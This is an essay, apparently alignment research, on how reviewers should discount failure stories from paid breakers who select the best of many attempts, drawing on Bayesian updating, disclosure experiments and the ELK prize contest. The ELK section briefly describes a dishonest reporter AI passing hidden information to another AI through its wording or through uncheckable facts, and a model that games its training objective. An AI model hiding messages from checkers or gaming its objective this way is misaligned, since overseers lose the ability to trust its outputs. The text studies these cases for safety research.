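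Bounty platforms have tried to discourage weak reports with rules that make submission harder or more expensive. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists several, including mandatory working demonstrations, deposits that a platform keeps if a report is spam, and a limit of one report a day for newcomers. A demonstration should lower *b*, and a deposit gives the searcher a reason to hold back doubtful reports. But these rules also burden skilled researchers, and they don't affect attackers, who never use the platform. In one calibration of the paper's economic model, stricter rules cut the number of expert searchers from about 26 to 9. The software company benefited only if processing reports was expensive enough to outweigh the damage from unreported flaws. Rules for alignment breakers could likewise drive away the people best able to find real flaws.

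### Does only the content of the argument matter?

A breaker might object that an argument is good or bad whoever makes it, so dismissing one because its author was paid is a fallacy. On this view, the reviewers should judge only the story itself.

The objection is correct when reviewers can check everything the conclusion depends on. In the model, a complete check means that no story about a sound proposal can pass, so *b* is zero. The false-alarm rate then stays at zero however many attempts the breaker makes, so a single accepted story is decisive.

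Demski argues in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* that selection matters less as the evidence becomes more decisive. He had once concluded that listeners should ignore a clever arguer's arguments and consider only what caused the arguer to take that side. But this would mean ignoring a mathematical proof whenever its author had looked only for proofs and never for disproofs, which he calls "bonkers". For a while he treated proofs as an exception and went on discounting every other argument as cherry-picked. He later came to see proofs as the extreme end of a continuum.

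The effort model gives the same continuum. Suppose a demanding review lets through a story about a sound proposal only once in 10,000 attempts, while *a* stays at 0.1. After 100 attempts, the false-alarm rate is 1% and a story has a ratio of about 100, so reviewers could mostly ignore the breaker's pay. But if an AI breaker made 10,000 attempts, the false-alarm rate would be 63% and the ratio would fall to 1.6. An AI breaker may therefore need a stricter review than a human one, because it can produce stories with almost no effort.

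Reviewers can often check that a failure story is consistent, but they can't tell from the story alone how likely a realistic training run is to produce the failure. The breaker chose this scenario from among many, and even a fair reader can't tell from it how many of the others didn't work.

Partial checks can also miss fabricated evidence. LWN, a news site about free software, describes a report that curl received in May 2025 of a "novel exploit" in its handling of the HTTP/3 protocol. The report looked credible and included a proof of concept, setup instructions and debugger output. But the function it named did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Until someone looked up the function, the reporter's motives were relevant, because a person hoping for a bounty had a reason to send a convincing report whether or not there was a bug. Looking it up settled the matter regardless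 of motive. A story about a future AI system may have no code to check, in which case the breaker's motives remain relevant.

Giving a paid breaker's story no weight would be just as wrong. Demski's earlier view came from an essay by Yudkowsky, in which an arguer takes whichever side pays more and then looks for arguments to support it. The arguer's choice of side is evidence only of which side paid more. But it is often hard to make a convincing case for a false claim, so the arguer's success in making a convincing case is still some evidence that the claim is true. It would be no evidence only if the arguer could succeed equally often whether the claim was true or false. If breakers can tell convincing failure stories equally often about sound and flawed alignment proposals, the reviewers are accepting stories for the wrong reasons and should change what they accept.

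Demski recommends estimating how convincing a case to expect from this arguer, given the selection, and updating on how the actual case differs. A strained story from a well-funded team that searched for months may therefore be good news for the builder, even if the same story from a colleague after ten minutes would be worrying.

### The ELK prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), in which a strong breaker faced many proposals. Outsiders acted as builders, and the organisation's own researchers judged the entries and looked for counterexamples. *ELK prize results* lists a final total of 197 proposals, with $274,000 awarded in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. An earlier announcement, *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, covers only the first 30 proposals and $70,000 of prizes.

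A prize meant that the judges thought a proposal handled every counterexample listed so far. Roughly 32 of the 197 proposals (16%) met that standard. But the judges also sorted about 90% of the submissions into families by the counterexamples that defeated them, and every prize-winning family had at least one counterexample. They did not say how many proposals survived the new counterexamples as well.

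For any breaker with a record like this, the defeat rate limits how much a defeat can raise the probability that a proposal is flawed. Suppose a share *p* of all proposals is flawed and the breaker defeats a share *w* of all proposals. Even if the breaker defeats every flawed proposal, only *p*/*w* of the defeated proposals are flawed. If the breaker defeats every proposal, a defeat doesn't change the probability of a flaw. If the breaker defeats 95% of proposals, a defeat can raise that probability from 50% to at most 53%, or from 90% to at most 95%.

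Under this limit, the contest's old counterexamples, which stopped about 84% of proposals, could shift belief only a little. If half of the entries were flawed in the practical sense, being stopped by one of these counterexamples could raise the probability that an entry was flawed to no more than 60%. The new counterexamples, which reached every family described, could do even less to distinguish a flawed proposal from a sound one. A near-perfect record might mean that almost every entry was flawed, or that the standard would defeat almost anything. To tell which, reviewers would need to see how the breaker does against methods they already know to be sound.

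The 197 entries were not independent tests. They overlapped more than the judges had expected, and the judges had already considered most of the approaches. When several people submitted similar ideas, the Alignment Research Center could publish a counterexample that later entrants also had to answer, so the list of counterexamples grew during the contest. The contest rules also describe a general-purpose strategy called "get what you train for", in which the breaker considers a model that chooses its answers purely to minimise whatever measure of error the builder proposes. A builder can reply that training would not produce such a model, or that the method works even if it does. But a breaker who can start with the same objection to every proposal will find many failure stories that provide little evidence about any particular one.

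This limit applies to people who take a defeat in the contest as a sign that the method would fail in a real training run. It doesn't undermine the contest's worst-case purpose, and the organisers acknowledged that their cases "may or may not come up in practice".

Some readers can learn more from what the breaker had to assume. One family of proposals rewarded the reporter (the component that answers questions about the vault) if a second AI could use its answers. The judges first replied that a dishonest reporter could pass hidden information to the second AI through its wording. They thought this channel would essentially always be available, so proposals that failed this way got only an honorable mention. Some builders closed the channel by stripping out the wording and requiring answers to be consistent with one another. The reporter would then have to hide its message in facts that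 people could not check, such as events on the far side of the moon. Since it might not be able to do this efficiently, the judges decided that the counterexample needed a substantive extra assumption about the world, and they awarded prizes to the proposals that forced them to make it.

Another family of proposals compressed the predictor's internal state so that the reporter could still answer questions but would find it hard to infer what a human would believe. The judges were unsure whether their counterexample was computationally feasible, and acknowledged that the proposal seemed to make it harder for a bad reporter to succeed. They expected that in practice the best compressor would translate honestly in some places and imitate human beliefs in others. The breaker still won under the rules, but these remarks make the proposal look better than one defeated by a trick with wording.

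More recent work at the organisation aims to supply the missing probability. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a hoped-for method that would monitor training, detect structure as the model acquires it, and use that structure to estimate quantities such as the probability of catastrophic failure. Developers could then have an estimate even if no test had produced a catastrophe, and the estimate would not depend on how hard anyone had searched for a failure story.

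## Judging the best story out of many

Reviewers can usually read a breaker's story and judge how strong it is, which the yes-or-no model in the last section ignored. But a breaker who tries many ideas and submits the best one will usually have a good story, so reviewers have to compare it with what the same search would produce even if the proposal were sound.

### Stronger or weaker than expected

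Demski's rule in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* is to update on how the evidence differs from what was expected. A mildly damaging story can therefore count in a proposal's favour if the search should have produced a more damaging one.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar argument on Econlib in 2019. He says people reading an article in favour of a claim should ask whether the evidence is stronger or weaker than they expected, and become less confident in the claim if it is weaker. People tend to assume that such an article will either make them more confident or have no effect. But if a brilliant friend offers only mediocre arguments for a view, the view is probably weak, because the friend would have found better arguments if there were any.

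A commenter, Peter Gerdes, pointed out that the wording can lead readers to overlook the evidence from a study's arrival. They might lower their confidence in a claim because a new study is weaker than a typical study supporting it, even though they may not have expected a study at all. Suppose a breaker submits stories about 95% of flawed proposals and 40% of sound ones. The arrival of a story then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 in favor of a flaw. If the story is weak for its kind, with a ratio of 0.6, the combined ratio is about 1.4, so reviewers should still become slightly more confident that the proposal is flawed.

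Gerdes also objected that people on social media rarely make the best case they can, so a bad argument there is little evidence of whether better ones exist. The objection applies less to a breaker whose pay depends on convincing reviewers. Still, a weak story may mean that the breaker is weak, and reviewers who know little about the breaker should allow for that.

Gwern's notes *Biased information as anti-information* (2012) give a numerical example. Arguments for a claim have an average quality of 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2 either way. Someone presents their four best arguments, which score 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07, all above both averages. If the speaker had only those four, the arguments favour the claim by a likelihood ratio of 2.3. If the speaker chose them from six, the ratio falls to 1.29. If the speaker chose them from ten,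 it falls to 0.40, and the same four arguments become evidence against the claim, because someone with ten arguments for a true claim would probably have had better ones to offer.

People do sometimes reason this way. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins tested it in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) with a game about five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. A judge has to decide whether their average length is above or below 5 inches. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer", and the other wins if the judge says "shorter". Both contestants can see all the sticks, and each shows the judge one.

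Suppose the "longer" contestant shows a 6-inch stick. If it is the longest of the five, and lengths are spread evenly over the range, the other four will average about 3.5 inches and all five about 4. The overall average is then below 5 inches, even though the stick shown is longer than 5 and at face value supports the "longer" side.

Barnett and colleagues found that the effect of a weak stick depended on how people thought the contestant had chosen it. They first asked 723 participants which stick they would expect a contestant to show, then had them act as the judge. About two-thirds expected the strongest one. When these participants saw a weak stick, their average rating was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral and higher numbers favoured the contestant's side, so the evidence had backfired. The other participants' average was 50.1.

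### The best of twenty

Suppose reviewers can score the strength of any failure story. Scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for stories about sound proposals or 1 for stories about flawed ones. The breaker comes up with *k* independent stories and submits the strongest, which scores 2.

If the breaker had only one story, the likelihood ratio is the height of the "flawed" curve at 2 divided by the height of the "sound" curve there, which is about 4.5. If the story is the best of *k*, the reviewers also know that the other *k* − 1 stories scored below 2. Each had an 84% chance of doing so if the proposal is flawed and a 98% chance if it is sound. For a best score of *x*, the ratio is

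likelihood ratio = [φ(*x* − 1) / φ(*x*)] × [Φ(*x* − 1) / Φ(*x*)]ᵏ⁻¹

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the probability of falling below a given point on it. With *x* = 2, this is about 4.5 × 0.86ᵏ⁻¹. Each weaker story that the breaker left out therefore lowers the odds of a flaw by about 14%.

| Stories tried | Average best score, sound | Average best score, flawed | Ratio if the best scores 2 | Ratio if the best scores 3 |
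|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 11 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.26 | 8 |

Reviewers who start at 50% should move up to 82% if the story was the breaker's only idea, but only to 54% if it was the best of ten. They should stay at 50% if it was the best of about eleven, and drop to 21% if it was the best of twenty.

The middle columns show how this fits Demski's rule. With ten attempts, the best score averages 1.5 for a sound proposal and 2.5 for a flawed one. A score of 2 is halfway, so it hardly favours either. With twenty attempts, the averages are 1.9 and 2.9, so a score of 2 is about what a sound proposal would produce.

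If the proposal is sound, even twenty attempts rarely produce a story strong enough to score 3, so reviewers can mostly ignore the length of a search that short. They need to account for a much longer search, because the ratio for a score of 3 falls to 1.4 if the story is the best of a hundred.

These figures assume that the stories are independent, but a breaker often reworks the same few ideas. If twenty stories are four ideas, each written up five times with the same score, the best of them is the best of four, and a best score of 2 has a ratio of 2.9. More realistically, the scores might be partly correlated because stories about one proposal rely on the same assumption about training. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.5, the ratio for the best of twenty is about 1.4, compared with 0.26 for independent stories. At a correlation of 1, it is 4.5, the same as for a single story.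 A weak best story from a long search is therefore reassuring only if the breaker tried substantially different ideas.

The calculation also needs a value for *k*. If the breaker keeps *k* private, reviewers face a harder problem, which *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* models.

### Can a longer search make the best story more informative?

The table covers only two scores, so it doesn't show that reviewers would be better off with one story picked at random than with the best of twenty. A score that becomes weaker evidence of a flaw under selection may also become stronger evidence of soundness. To find out whether selection helps reviewers overall, we have to average over all the scores they might see.

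*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) answers this question for a general class of problems. An evaluator wants to know some quantity, and each observation equals that quantity plus random noise. The evaluator sees either one random observation or the highest of *k*, and knows which. Selection pushes the observation up, but an evaluator who knows *k* can allow for that. How much the evaluator learns then depends on whether selection also makes the observation more or less variable.

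With normal noise, the best of ten draws varies less than a single draw, with a standard deviation of about 0.59 instead of 1. The average gap between flawed and sound proposals is still 1, so they are easier to tell apart. With exponential noise, which has a long upper tail, the standard deviation instead rises from 1 to about 1.24. With Gumbel noise, a distribution common in the study of extreme values, the best of *k* has the same shape as a single draw and is just shifted upwards.

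More draws always help the evaluator if the noise has a thinner upper tail than a Gumbel distribution, and always hurt if the tail is thicker. If *F* is the probability that the noise falls below a given value, the tail is thinner in this sense when the logarithm of −log *F* is concave (bends downwards) and thicker when it is convex. For Gumbel noise, this function is a straight line. Some distributions meet neither condition, and for those, whether more draws help can depend on the decision the evaluator faces.

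The table below applies this to a simple review. Half of all proposals are flawed, stories about flawed proposals score 1 point higher on average, and reviewers use the cutoff that gives the fewest mistakes. Each percentage is the share of proposals they misclassify.

| Noise in story scores | One random story | Best of 10 | Best of a limitless number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31% | 19% | 0% |
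| Gumbel | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Exponential | 18% | 31% | 32% |

The figures can be compared only within a row, because the three kinds of noise differ in size and shape. With normal noise, selecting the best of ten stories reduces mistakes by more than a third, but with exponential noise it increases them by about 70%.

The last column reflects a separate result about very large searches. The evaluator eventually learns the full truth from the best draw if the upper tail of the noise thins out faster and faster, as a normal tail does. This can be slow, since the best of a thousand normal draws still has a standard deviation of about 0.35. Logistic noise is an intermediate case, in which extra draws always help but the evaluator never learns the full truth.

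In the French *agrégation*, a competition for teaching posts, candidates draw two subjects at random and choose one to present. If a candidate's performance across subjects is roughly normally distributed, examiners learn more from this than from assigning one subject, even though every candidate picks their stronger one. Examiners can also save effort, because the candidates compare the subjects themselves.

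Di Tillio and colleagues do not discuss failure stories, so applying their theorem here is an extrapolation. It suggests that the value of a long search depends on how often a sound proposal yields an exceptionally convincing story. If stories against sound proposals become rare very quickly as they get more convincing, a long search with a known number of attempts is useful, because a flawed proposal will eventually yield a story that a sound one almost never would. But some general-purpose objections may happen to fit a sound proposal unusually well. If this produces a long tail of very convincing stories, extra attempts mostly give the breaker more chances to find one of them, and reviewers learn less from the best of many stories than from a single attempt.

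No one seems to have measured which is closer to the truth. The theorem also assumes that the draws are independent and a flaw shifts all the scores by the same amount. A flaw might instead leave most scores unchanged and make one story devastating.

It also matters whether the breaker submits the best story they can find. A breaker who earns a flat fee for any accepted story has little reason to keep searching after finding one that will pass. Suppose a story needs a score of at least 1.5 to be accepted, and the breaker keeps trying until one reaches it. About 31% of stories about flawed proposals score that high, compared with 7% of stories about sound ones. The submitted story is then a random draw from the acceptable ones, and a score of 2 has a ratio of 4.5 × 0.07/0.31, or about 1. Di Tillio and colleagues show that with normally distributed noise, this kind of selection harms the evaluator,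 while seeing the best of a fixed number of draws helps. A breaker who always makes twenty attempts and submits the best may therefore tell reviewers more than one who stops at the first success.

### Showing a few signals out of many

In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom published a model that underlies much of the research on selective disclosure. A sender sees *N* pieces of evidence and can show a receiver up to *K* of them. The sender cannot fake evidence and wants the receiver to form the most favourable belief possible. In the model's main equilibrium, the sender shows the *K* most favourable pieces. The receiver expects this and assumes that nothing left out is more favourable than the least favourable piece shown. A breaker who tries twenty stories and submits one corresponds to *N* = 20 and *K* = 1.

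Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested a version of this model on 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. A computer picks a red or yellow urn with equal probability. Each urn holds balls marked A to D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls are As and 10% are Ds, and in the yellow urn these shares are reversed. The sender sees the colour of the urn and the letters on *N* balls drawn from it, then shows up to *K* of those balls to the receiver. The receiver states a probability that the urn is red and earns more, on average, for accuracy. The sender earns more the higher that probability is.

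The six treatments combined two values of *K* (1 and 3) with three values of *N* (equal to *K*, 10 and 50). Everyone knew both numbers. Each student kept the same role for 30 rounds and learned the outcome after each round, including which balls the sender had to choose from. Farina and colleagues analysed the last 15 rounds, when the students had had time to learn.

An A from a single ball has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of the red urn, which happens to match the single story in the worked example. If the sender shows the best of ten balls, the ratio for an A falls to 1.5, because the yellow urn also produces at least one A about 65% of the time. With fifty balls, almost every sender has an A to show, so the ratio falls to 1.005.

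With normal noise, by contrast, the best of a huge number of draws eventually reveals the truth, because scores on a bell curve can always go higher and the best score from a flawed proposal can stay ahead of the best from a sound one. Letter grades stop at A, so with enough draws everyone reaches the top. Similarly, if reviewers rate failure stories on a short scale, such as one that ends at "clearly plausible", a long enough search will reach the top for flawed and sound proposals alike. A finer scale would preserve more of the difference between them.

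Most senders selected heavily. Farina and colleagues calculated a grade average for the balls shown, counting an A as 4 and a D or a withheld ball as 1. When senders could show one ball, the average rose from 2.31 with one ball available to 3.63 with ten. When they could show three, it rose from 2.27 with three available to 3.54 with fifty. In the last 15 rounds, 56% of senders showed their best balls at least 80% of the time. A minority avoided misleading the receiver, showing their best balls when the urn was red but often showing poor ones when it was yellow, which earned them less money. This group made up 9% of senders who could show three balls out of ten, and 17% of those who could show three out of fifty.

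Receivers became more sceptical as *N* increased. After seeing a single A, they put the probability of a red urn at 82% on average when the sender had one ball, and at 64% when the sender had fifty. If every sender had shown their best ball, the correct answers would have been 82% and just over 50%.

Because some senders held back, a fairer benchmark is the best answer given what senders actually did. When the sender had ten or fifty balls, receivers' answers were 17 to 28 percentage points lower than in treatments where *N* equals *K*, for balls with the same grade average. By this benchmark, they should have been 26 to 43 points lower. Receivers made about two-thirds of the necessary correction in three of the four treatments with selection, and about 80% in the other.

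Their remaining over-optimism was moderate. On average, answers were too high by this many percentage points:

| Balls the sender could show | *N* = *K* | *N* = 10 | *N* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 12.1 |

The errors in the *N* = *K* column come largely from senders who withheld evidence. When senders showed everything they had, answers were about 5 points too high with one ball and did not differ significantly from the best answer with three.

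Receivers whose answers are off by 10 or 12 points can miss much of the useful information in the senders' choices. Farina and colleagues compared how well real receivers' answers tracked the colour of the urn with how well an ideal receiver's would have, given the senders' behaviour. When senders could show three balls out of fifty, the correlation was 0.15 for the real receivers and 0.39 for the ideal one.

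A larger pool sometimes made senders more informative. When they could show three balls, the ideal receiver's correlation rose from 0.73 with three balls available to 0.82 with ten, then fell to 0.39 with fifty. With more balls to choose from, a sender with a yellow urn is more likely to have three good ones. But if the best three are still poor, that is stronger evidence that the urn is yellow. The second effect can outweigh the first in a moderate pool, but not in a very large one.

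Farina and colleagues could reproduce the pattern of errors by assuming that some receivers allow fully for selection and others take what they see at face value. If reviewers split the same way, a panel's average estimate might look only slightly too high even though some members ignore the search entirely.

### Choosing which bin to open

Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested a smaller version of the problem, based on a researcher who chooses where to run a trial. There are two bins of 50 balls each. The balls in each bin are either all red or all blue, with equal probability. The researcher picks one bin to open, and an evaluator who sees its colour decides whether to approve a project. An evaluator who approves gains one point for every red ball in the two bins but loses 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher always wants approval.

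In half of the rounds, the researcher had no information when choosing. In the other half, the researcher first learned the colour of one bin, so the obvious strategy was to open that bin if it was red and the other one if it was blue. Researchers did this 84% of the time.

If the researcher follows this strategy, a red bin is weaker evidence than before, because the researcher had two chances to find one. The project's expected value after a red bin falls from 75 points to 67. An evaluator with a cost of 70 should therefore approve after an uninformed choice but not after an informed one. In practice, the approval rate fell only from 51% to 46%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

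A blue bin is like a weak best story. If the researcher chose without information, a blue bin leaves the project with an expected value of 25 points. An informed researcher would open a red bin if there were one, so a blue bin means that both are blue and the project is worth nothing. Yet evaluators with a cost of 10 approved 43% of the time. This was not clearly a mistake, because researchers opened a blue bin despite having a red one often enough to give a blue bin an expected value of about 12 points.

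Results from a further 18 evaluators provide a cleaner test. They played against computerised researchers that always followed the strategy, so a blue bin after an informed choice always meant the project was worth nothing. At a cost of 10, they approved it 37% of the time, compared with 88% after an uninformed choice. Many had understood what the blue bin meant, but those 37% of decisions were still wrong. At a cost of 70, approvals after a red bin fell from 65% to 46% when they should have fallen to zero.

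Degan and colleagues also calculated each side's expected earnings from how often players made each choice. When researchers could select, evaluators with costs of 10 or 40 earned slightly more, and those with a cost of 70 earned slightly less. This fits the theoretical finding that selection can help the person being persuaded. Researchers earned more from selecting when the evaluator's cost was 40 or 70. In theory, selecting should have reduced their earnings at 70, because fully rational evaluators would have stopped trusting red bins, but the real evaluators were not sceptical enough.

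Both experiments found that people who know about selection allow for some of it but not enough. However, Degan and colleagues had far fewer participants, and they varied whether the sender could select at all rather than how many items the sender could choose from.

### From students to expert reviewers

These students had advantages that reviewers of alignment proposals lack. They knew how many items the sender could choose from and how often each item turned up in each case, and the evidence they saw was always genuine. They also played many rounds and learned the right answer after each. Many still corrected too little for the sender's selection, so hidden searches and technical difficulty cannot fully explain the error. Reviewers may never learn whether a proposal would have worked, which makes it hard to improve with practice.

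Expert reviewers have other advantages, though. A student can only reason about how a ball marked A was chosen, while a reviewer can look for a contradiction in a failure story or ask the breaker for details. Reviewers may also know the breaker's earlier work and discuss the story with colleagues. But they may care about the outcome, whereas students do not care about the colour of an urn. A reviewer who helped design the proposal, or who distrusts anyone paid to attack it, might discount the story too much instead of too little.

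The experiments therefore give some reason to expect reviewers to underestimate the effect of a long search, but the 10-point error was measured with urns and letters and may not carry over to failure stories. A more direct test would be to give expert reviewers the same failure story, tell half of them it was the breaker's first idea and the other half it was the best of fifty, and compare their estimates.

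## Conservation of expected evidence

Reviewers who don't know a breaker's hit rate and false-alarm rate can still check whether their reactions to the search are consistent with each other. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the rule for this: a person's present belief must equal the average of their possible later beliefs, weighted by probability.

The rule takes two lines to derive. The breaker either reports a story about a flawed proposal or doesn't, so

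P(flaw) = P(flaw and story) + P(flaw and no story)

P(flaw) = P(flaw | story) × P(story) + P(flaw | no story) × P(no story)

where P(flaw | story) is the probability of a flaw once the breaker has reported a story.

The prolific breaker in the earlier example reports a failure story for 95 of 100 flawed proposals and 80 of 100 sound ones. If the initial belief that a proposal is flawed is 50%, the breaker will report a story 87.5% of the time, raising that belief to about 54%. The other 12.5% of searches find nothing and lower it to 20%, because they cover 5 flawed proposals and 20 sound ones. The average belief after a search is 0.875 × 54.3% + 0.125 × 20%, which is still 50%. Since stories are seven times as common as empty searches, an empty search has to lower belief by seven times as much as a story raises it.

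If an empty search would not lower the reviewers' belief at all, a story cannot raise it. If an empty search would lower it only slightly, a story cannot raise it much either. Suppose reviewers think a story is 87.5% likely and would go from 50% to 45% after an empty search. A story can then raise their belief by only 0.7 percentage points. Reviewers who plan to disregard an empty search because the breaker didn't look hard enough must also disregard any story that breaker finds.

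This exact trade-off holds only for a yes-or-no report. If stories vary in strength, the average includes every grade of story as well as the empty search. Suppose belief that a proposal is flawed starts at 50%, and a breaker delivers a strong story about 40% of flawed proposals and 10% of sound ones, a weak story about 40% and 70%, and nothing about 20% of each. An empty search leaves belief at 50%, and a strong story raises it to 80%. Weak stories offset this increase because each one lowers belief to 36%.

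Independent checking has a similar effect. Suppose reviewers test the prolific breaker's stories with a check that rejects nine in ten of those about sound proposals and none of those about flawed ones. Of the 200 proposals, 103 have a story that passes, and 95 of these are flawed, so a passing story raises belief that the proposal is flawed to 92%. Most of the offsetting decrease comes from the 72 stories that fail, each of which lowers that belief to zero. A passing story can therefore move reviewers strongly without an empty search moving them any more than before, but only if a failed check would have reassured them.

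### When every outcome counts against the proposal

*A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting*, a set of extracts from a 1631 book by the German Jesuit Friedrich Spee, describes how judges gathered evidence against a woman he calls Gaia. They treated an immoral life as evidence of witchcraft and a good life as equally strong evidence, because witches supposedly try to appear virtuous. If she was afraid in prison, that showed a guilty conscience, and if she was calm, that was typical of witches. If she refuted the charges, they took her eloquence as new evidence. People who heard that someone had denounced them looked guilty if they fled, and were said to be held in place by the devil if they stayed. Some inquisitors also received a bounty for every person they burned.

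Each of these inferences might sound reasonable to someone who heard only that one. Yudkowsky points out that any single case shows only one branch of the argument, and that Spee had seen enough cases to know them all. A bad life and an exceptionally good one could both be evidence of witchcraft if an ordinary life were evidence against it. But the judges treated every life as either bad or exceptionally good, so nothing Gaia had done could count in her favour.

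A reviewer makes the same mistake by treating a failure story as proof of danger and an empty search as proof that the flaw is subtle. Suppose this reviewer starts out 50% confident that the proposal is dangerous and would move to 60% after either result. One of the two results is certain to happen, so the reviewer should already be at 60% before the search, and neither result should change that estimate.

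An empty search can give a reviewer reason to worry more about subtle flaws, even though it lowers the overall probability of a flaw. Suppose that out of 200 proposals, 80 have an obvious flaw, 20 have a subtle flaw and 100 are sound, and that a breaker finds every obvious flaw, misses every subtle one and never raises a false alarm. After an empty search, the probability of a subtle flaw rises from 10% to 17%, but the probability of any flaw falls from 50% to the same 17%.

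Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996), in *When Several Bayesians Agree that There will be no Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*, give general conditions under which nobody can design an experiment that is certain to lower the probability of a hypothesis. They also consider an onlooker who accepts the investigator's statistical model but starts from a different belief. With a yes-or-no report, the starting belief doesn't affect the direction of the update. If stories are more common for flawed proposals, empty searches must be more common for sound ones, so anyone who was unsure becomes more confident that the proposal is flawed after a story and less confident after an empty search.

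### Predictable directions and silent breakers

The rule requires the average change in belief to be zero, but people sometimes misread it as saying they should never be able to predict the direction of the change. Demski corrects this in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* with the example of a universal law that someone already mostly believes. A counterexample could turn up at any time and destroy the belief, so each observation without one should strengthen it slightly. The believer can be as confident that the next change will be upwards as they are in the law itself. Reviewers facing the prolific breaker can likewise be 87.5% sure that they are about to become more worried, as long as they expect the increase to be small.

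The average shift also has to be zero only under the reviewers' own probabilities. Suppose they start with a 50% chance of a flaw and face the selective breaker, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. An onlooker who puts the chance of a flaw at 20% will expect an empty search 84% of the time, and will therefore expect the reviewers to end up at about 40% on average. The onlooker expects this drop because they disagree with the reviewers about the proposal, so it doesn't show that anyone is reasoning badly.

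Demski's other correction is to the slogan that "yes" requires the possibility of "no". He argues that it requires only the possibility of silence. For example, he can check whether he is awake by looking around and thinking carefully about it. This check hardly ever returns the answer "I am dreaming", but it is still a good one because he almost never manages to complete it in a dream. Similarly, a breaker can never certify that a proposal is sound, but a failure story can still be evidence against the proposal because the absence of a story would count in its favour. This does not hold if the breaker is certain to deliver a story.

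### How often a truthful arguer can succeed

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how often anyone can persuade a listener who knows the reporting rule. If the listener's belief starts at *p*, the probability that a truthful arguer pushes it to *q* or higher is at most *p*/*q*.

To prove this, let *r* be the probability that the belief ends at *q* or higher. Those outcomes contribute at least *r* × *q* to the average later belief, and the other outcomes contribute at least zero. The average must equal *p*, so *r* × *q* is at most *p*, and *r* is at most *p*/*q*.

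Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion* how an arguer can reach the limit. A prosecutor wants convictions, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% probable. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions for 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with one that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge is then exactly 50% sure of guilt in each of those 60 cases and convicts. No investigation could secure a higher conviction rate, because the limit is 0.30/0.50, or 60%.

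The judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing and holds the correct belief in every case, but the investigation does not increase her number of correct verdicts. She would acquit everyone without it and be right about the 70 innocent defendants. She is still right about 70 defendants after the investigation, because she convicts the 30 guilty ones and acquits 40 of the innocent ones.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot hide or distort a result after getting it. They also prove that a sender who can do so can do no better against a rational receiver, who allows for the possibility of concealment. So the 60% limit also applies to arguers who withhold results.

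Suppose reviewers think a proposal has a 20% chance of being flawed and will reject it if that chance reaches 50%. A breaker can get at most 40% of such proposals rejected. To do so, the breaker must tell stories about all 20 flawed proposals in a hundred (a hit rate of 100%) and 20 of the 80 sound ones (a false-alarm rate of 25%). If the breaker told stories about more of the sound ones, a story would leave the reviewers below 50%, and they would reject nothing. The prolific breaker's stories would bring them only to 23%.

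A higher threshold for rejection protects sound proposals much more than flawed ones. If proposals are rejected when their probability of a flaw reaches *q*, at most a fraction 1 − *q* of the rejected proposals can be sound. With a 20% prior probability of a flaw, a breaker can therefore get at most 25% of sound proposals rejected at a threshold of 50%, about 6% at 80%, and about 1% at 95%. A breaker who never raised a false alarm could still get every flawed proposal rejected at any of these thresholds.

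The limit can also be used in reverse, to infer the minimum share of guilty defendants from the conviction rate. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) imagines an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know how many defendants are guilty, only that an experienced judge convicts 40% of them. At one extreme, earlier prosecutors were as skilful as possible, and half of the convicted defendants and none of the acquitted ones were guilty, so 20% of all defendants were guilty. Similarly, if well-informed reviewers reject any proposal they think is at least 50% likely to be flawed, and they reject 40% of proposals, at least 20% of all proposals must be flawed.

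If a breaker persuades reviewers more often than the limit allows, their prior is wrong or they misunderstand the search. In the earlier example of a hundred attempts, reviewers who thought the story came from a first attempt went from 50% to 83%. A move that large should happen in at most 60% of reviews, but the breaker would have a story to show in about 93% of them.

### A worry that rises with every review

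In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) describes how he kept growing more worried as new AI models came out, even though he had expected AI to improve quickly. In 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled that estimate. By the *p*/*q* limit, the probability that a belief will ever grow *x*-fold is at most 1/*x*, so in 2021 he should have thought it no more than 50% likely that his estimate would ever double.

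He could have found the problem without any new evidence. He had estimated a 65% chance that the advanced AI systems the risk depended on would arrive, so a total risk of 5% implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% once they existed. He expected to be far more worried than that. Reviewers can make the same calculation by estimating how worried a plausible story would make them and how likely the breaker is to deliver one.

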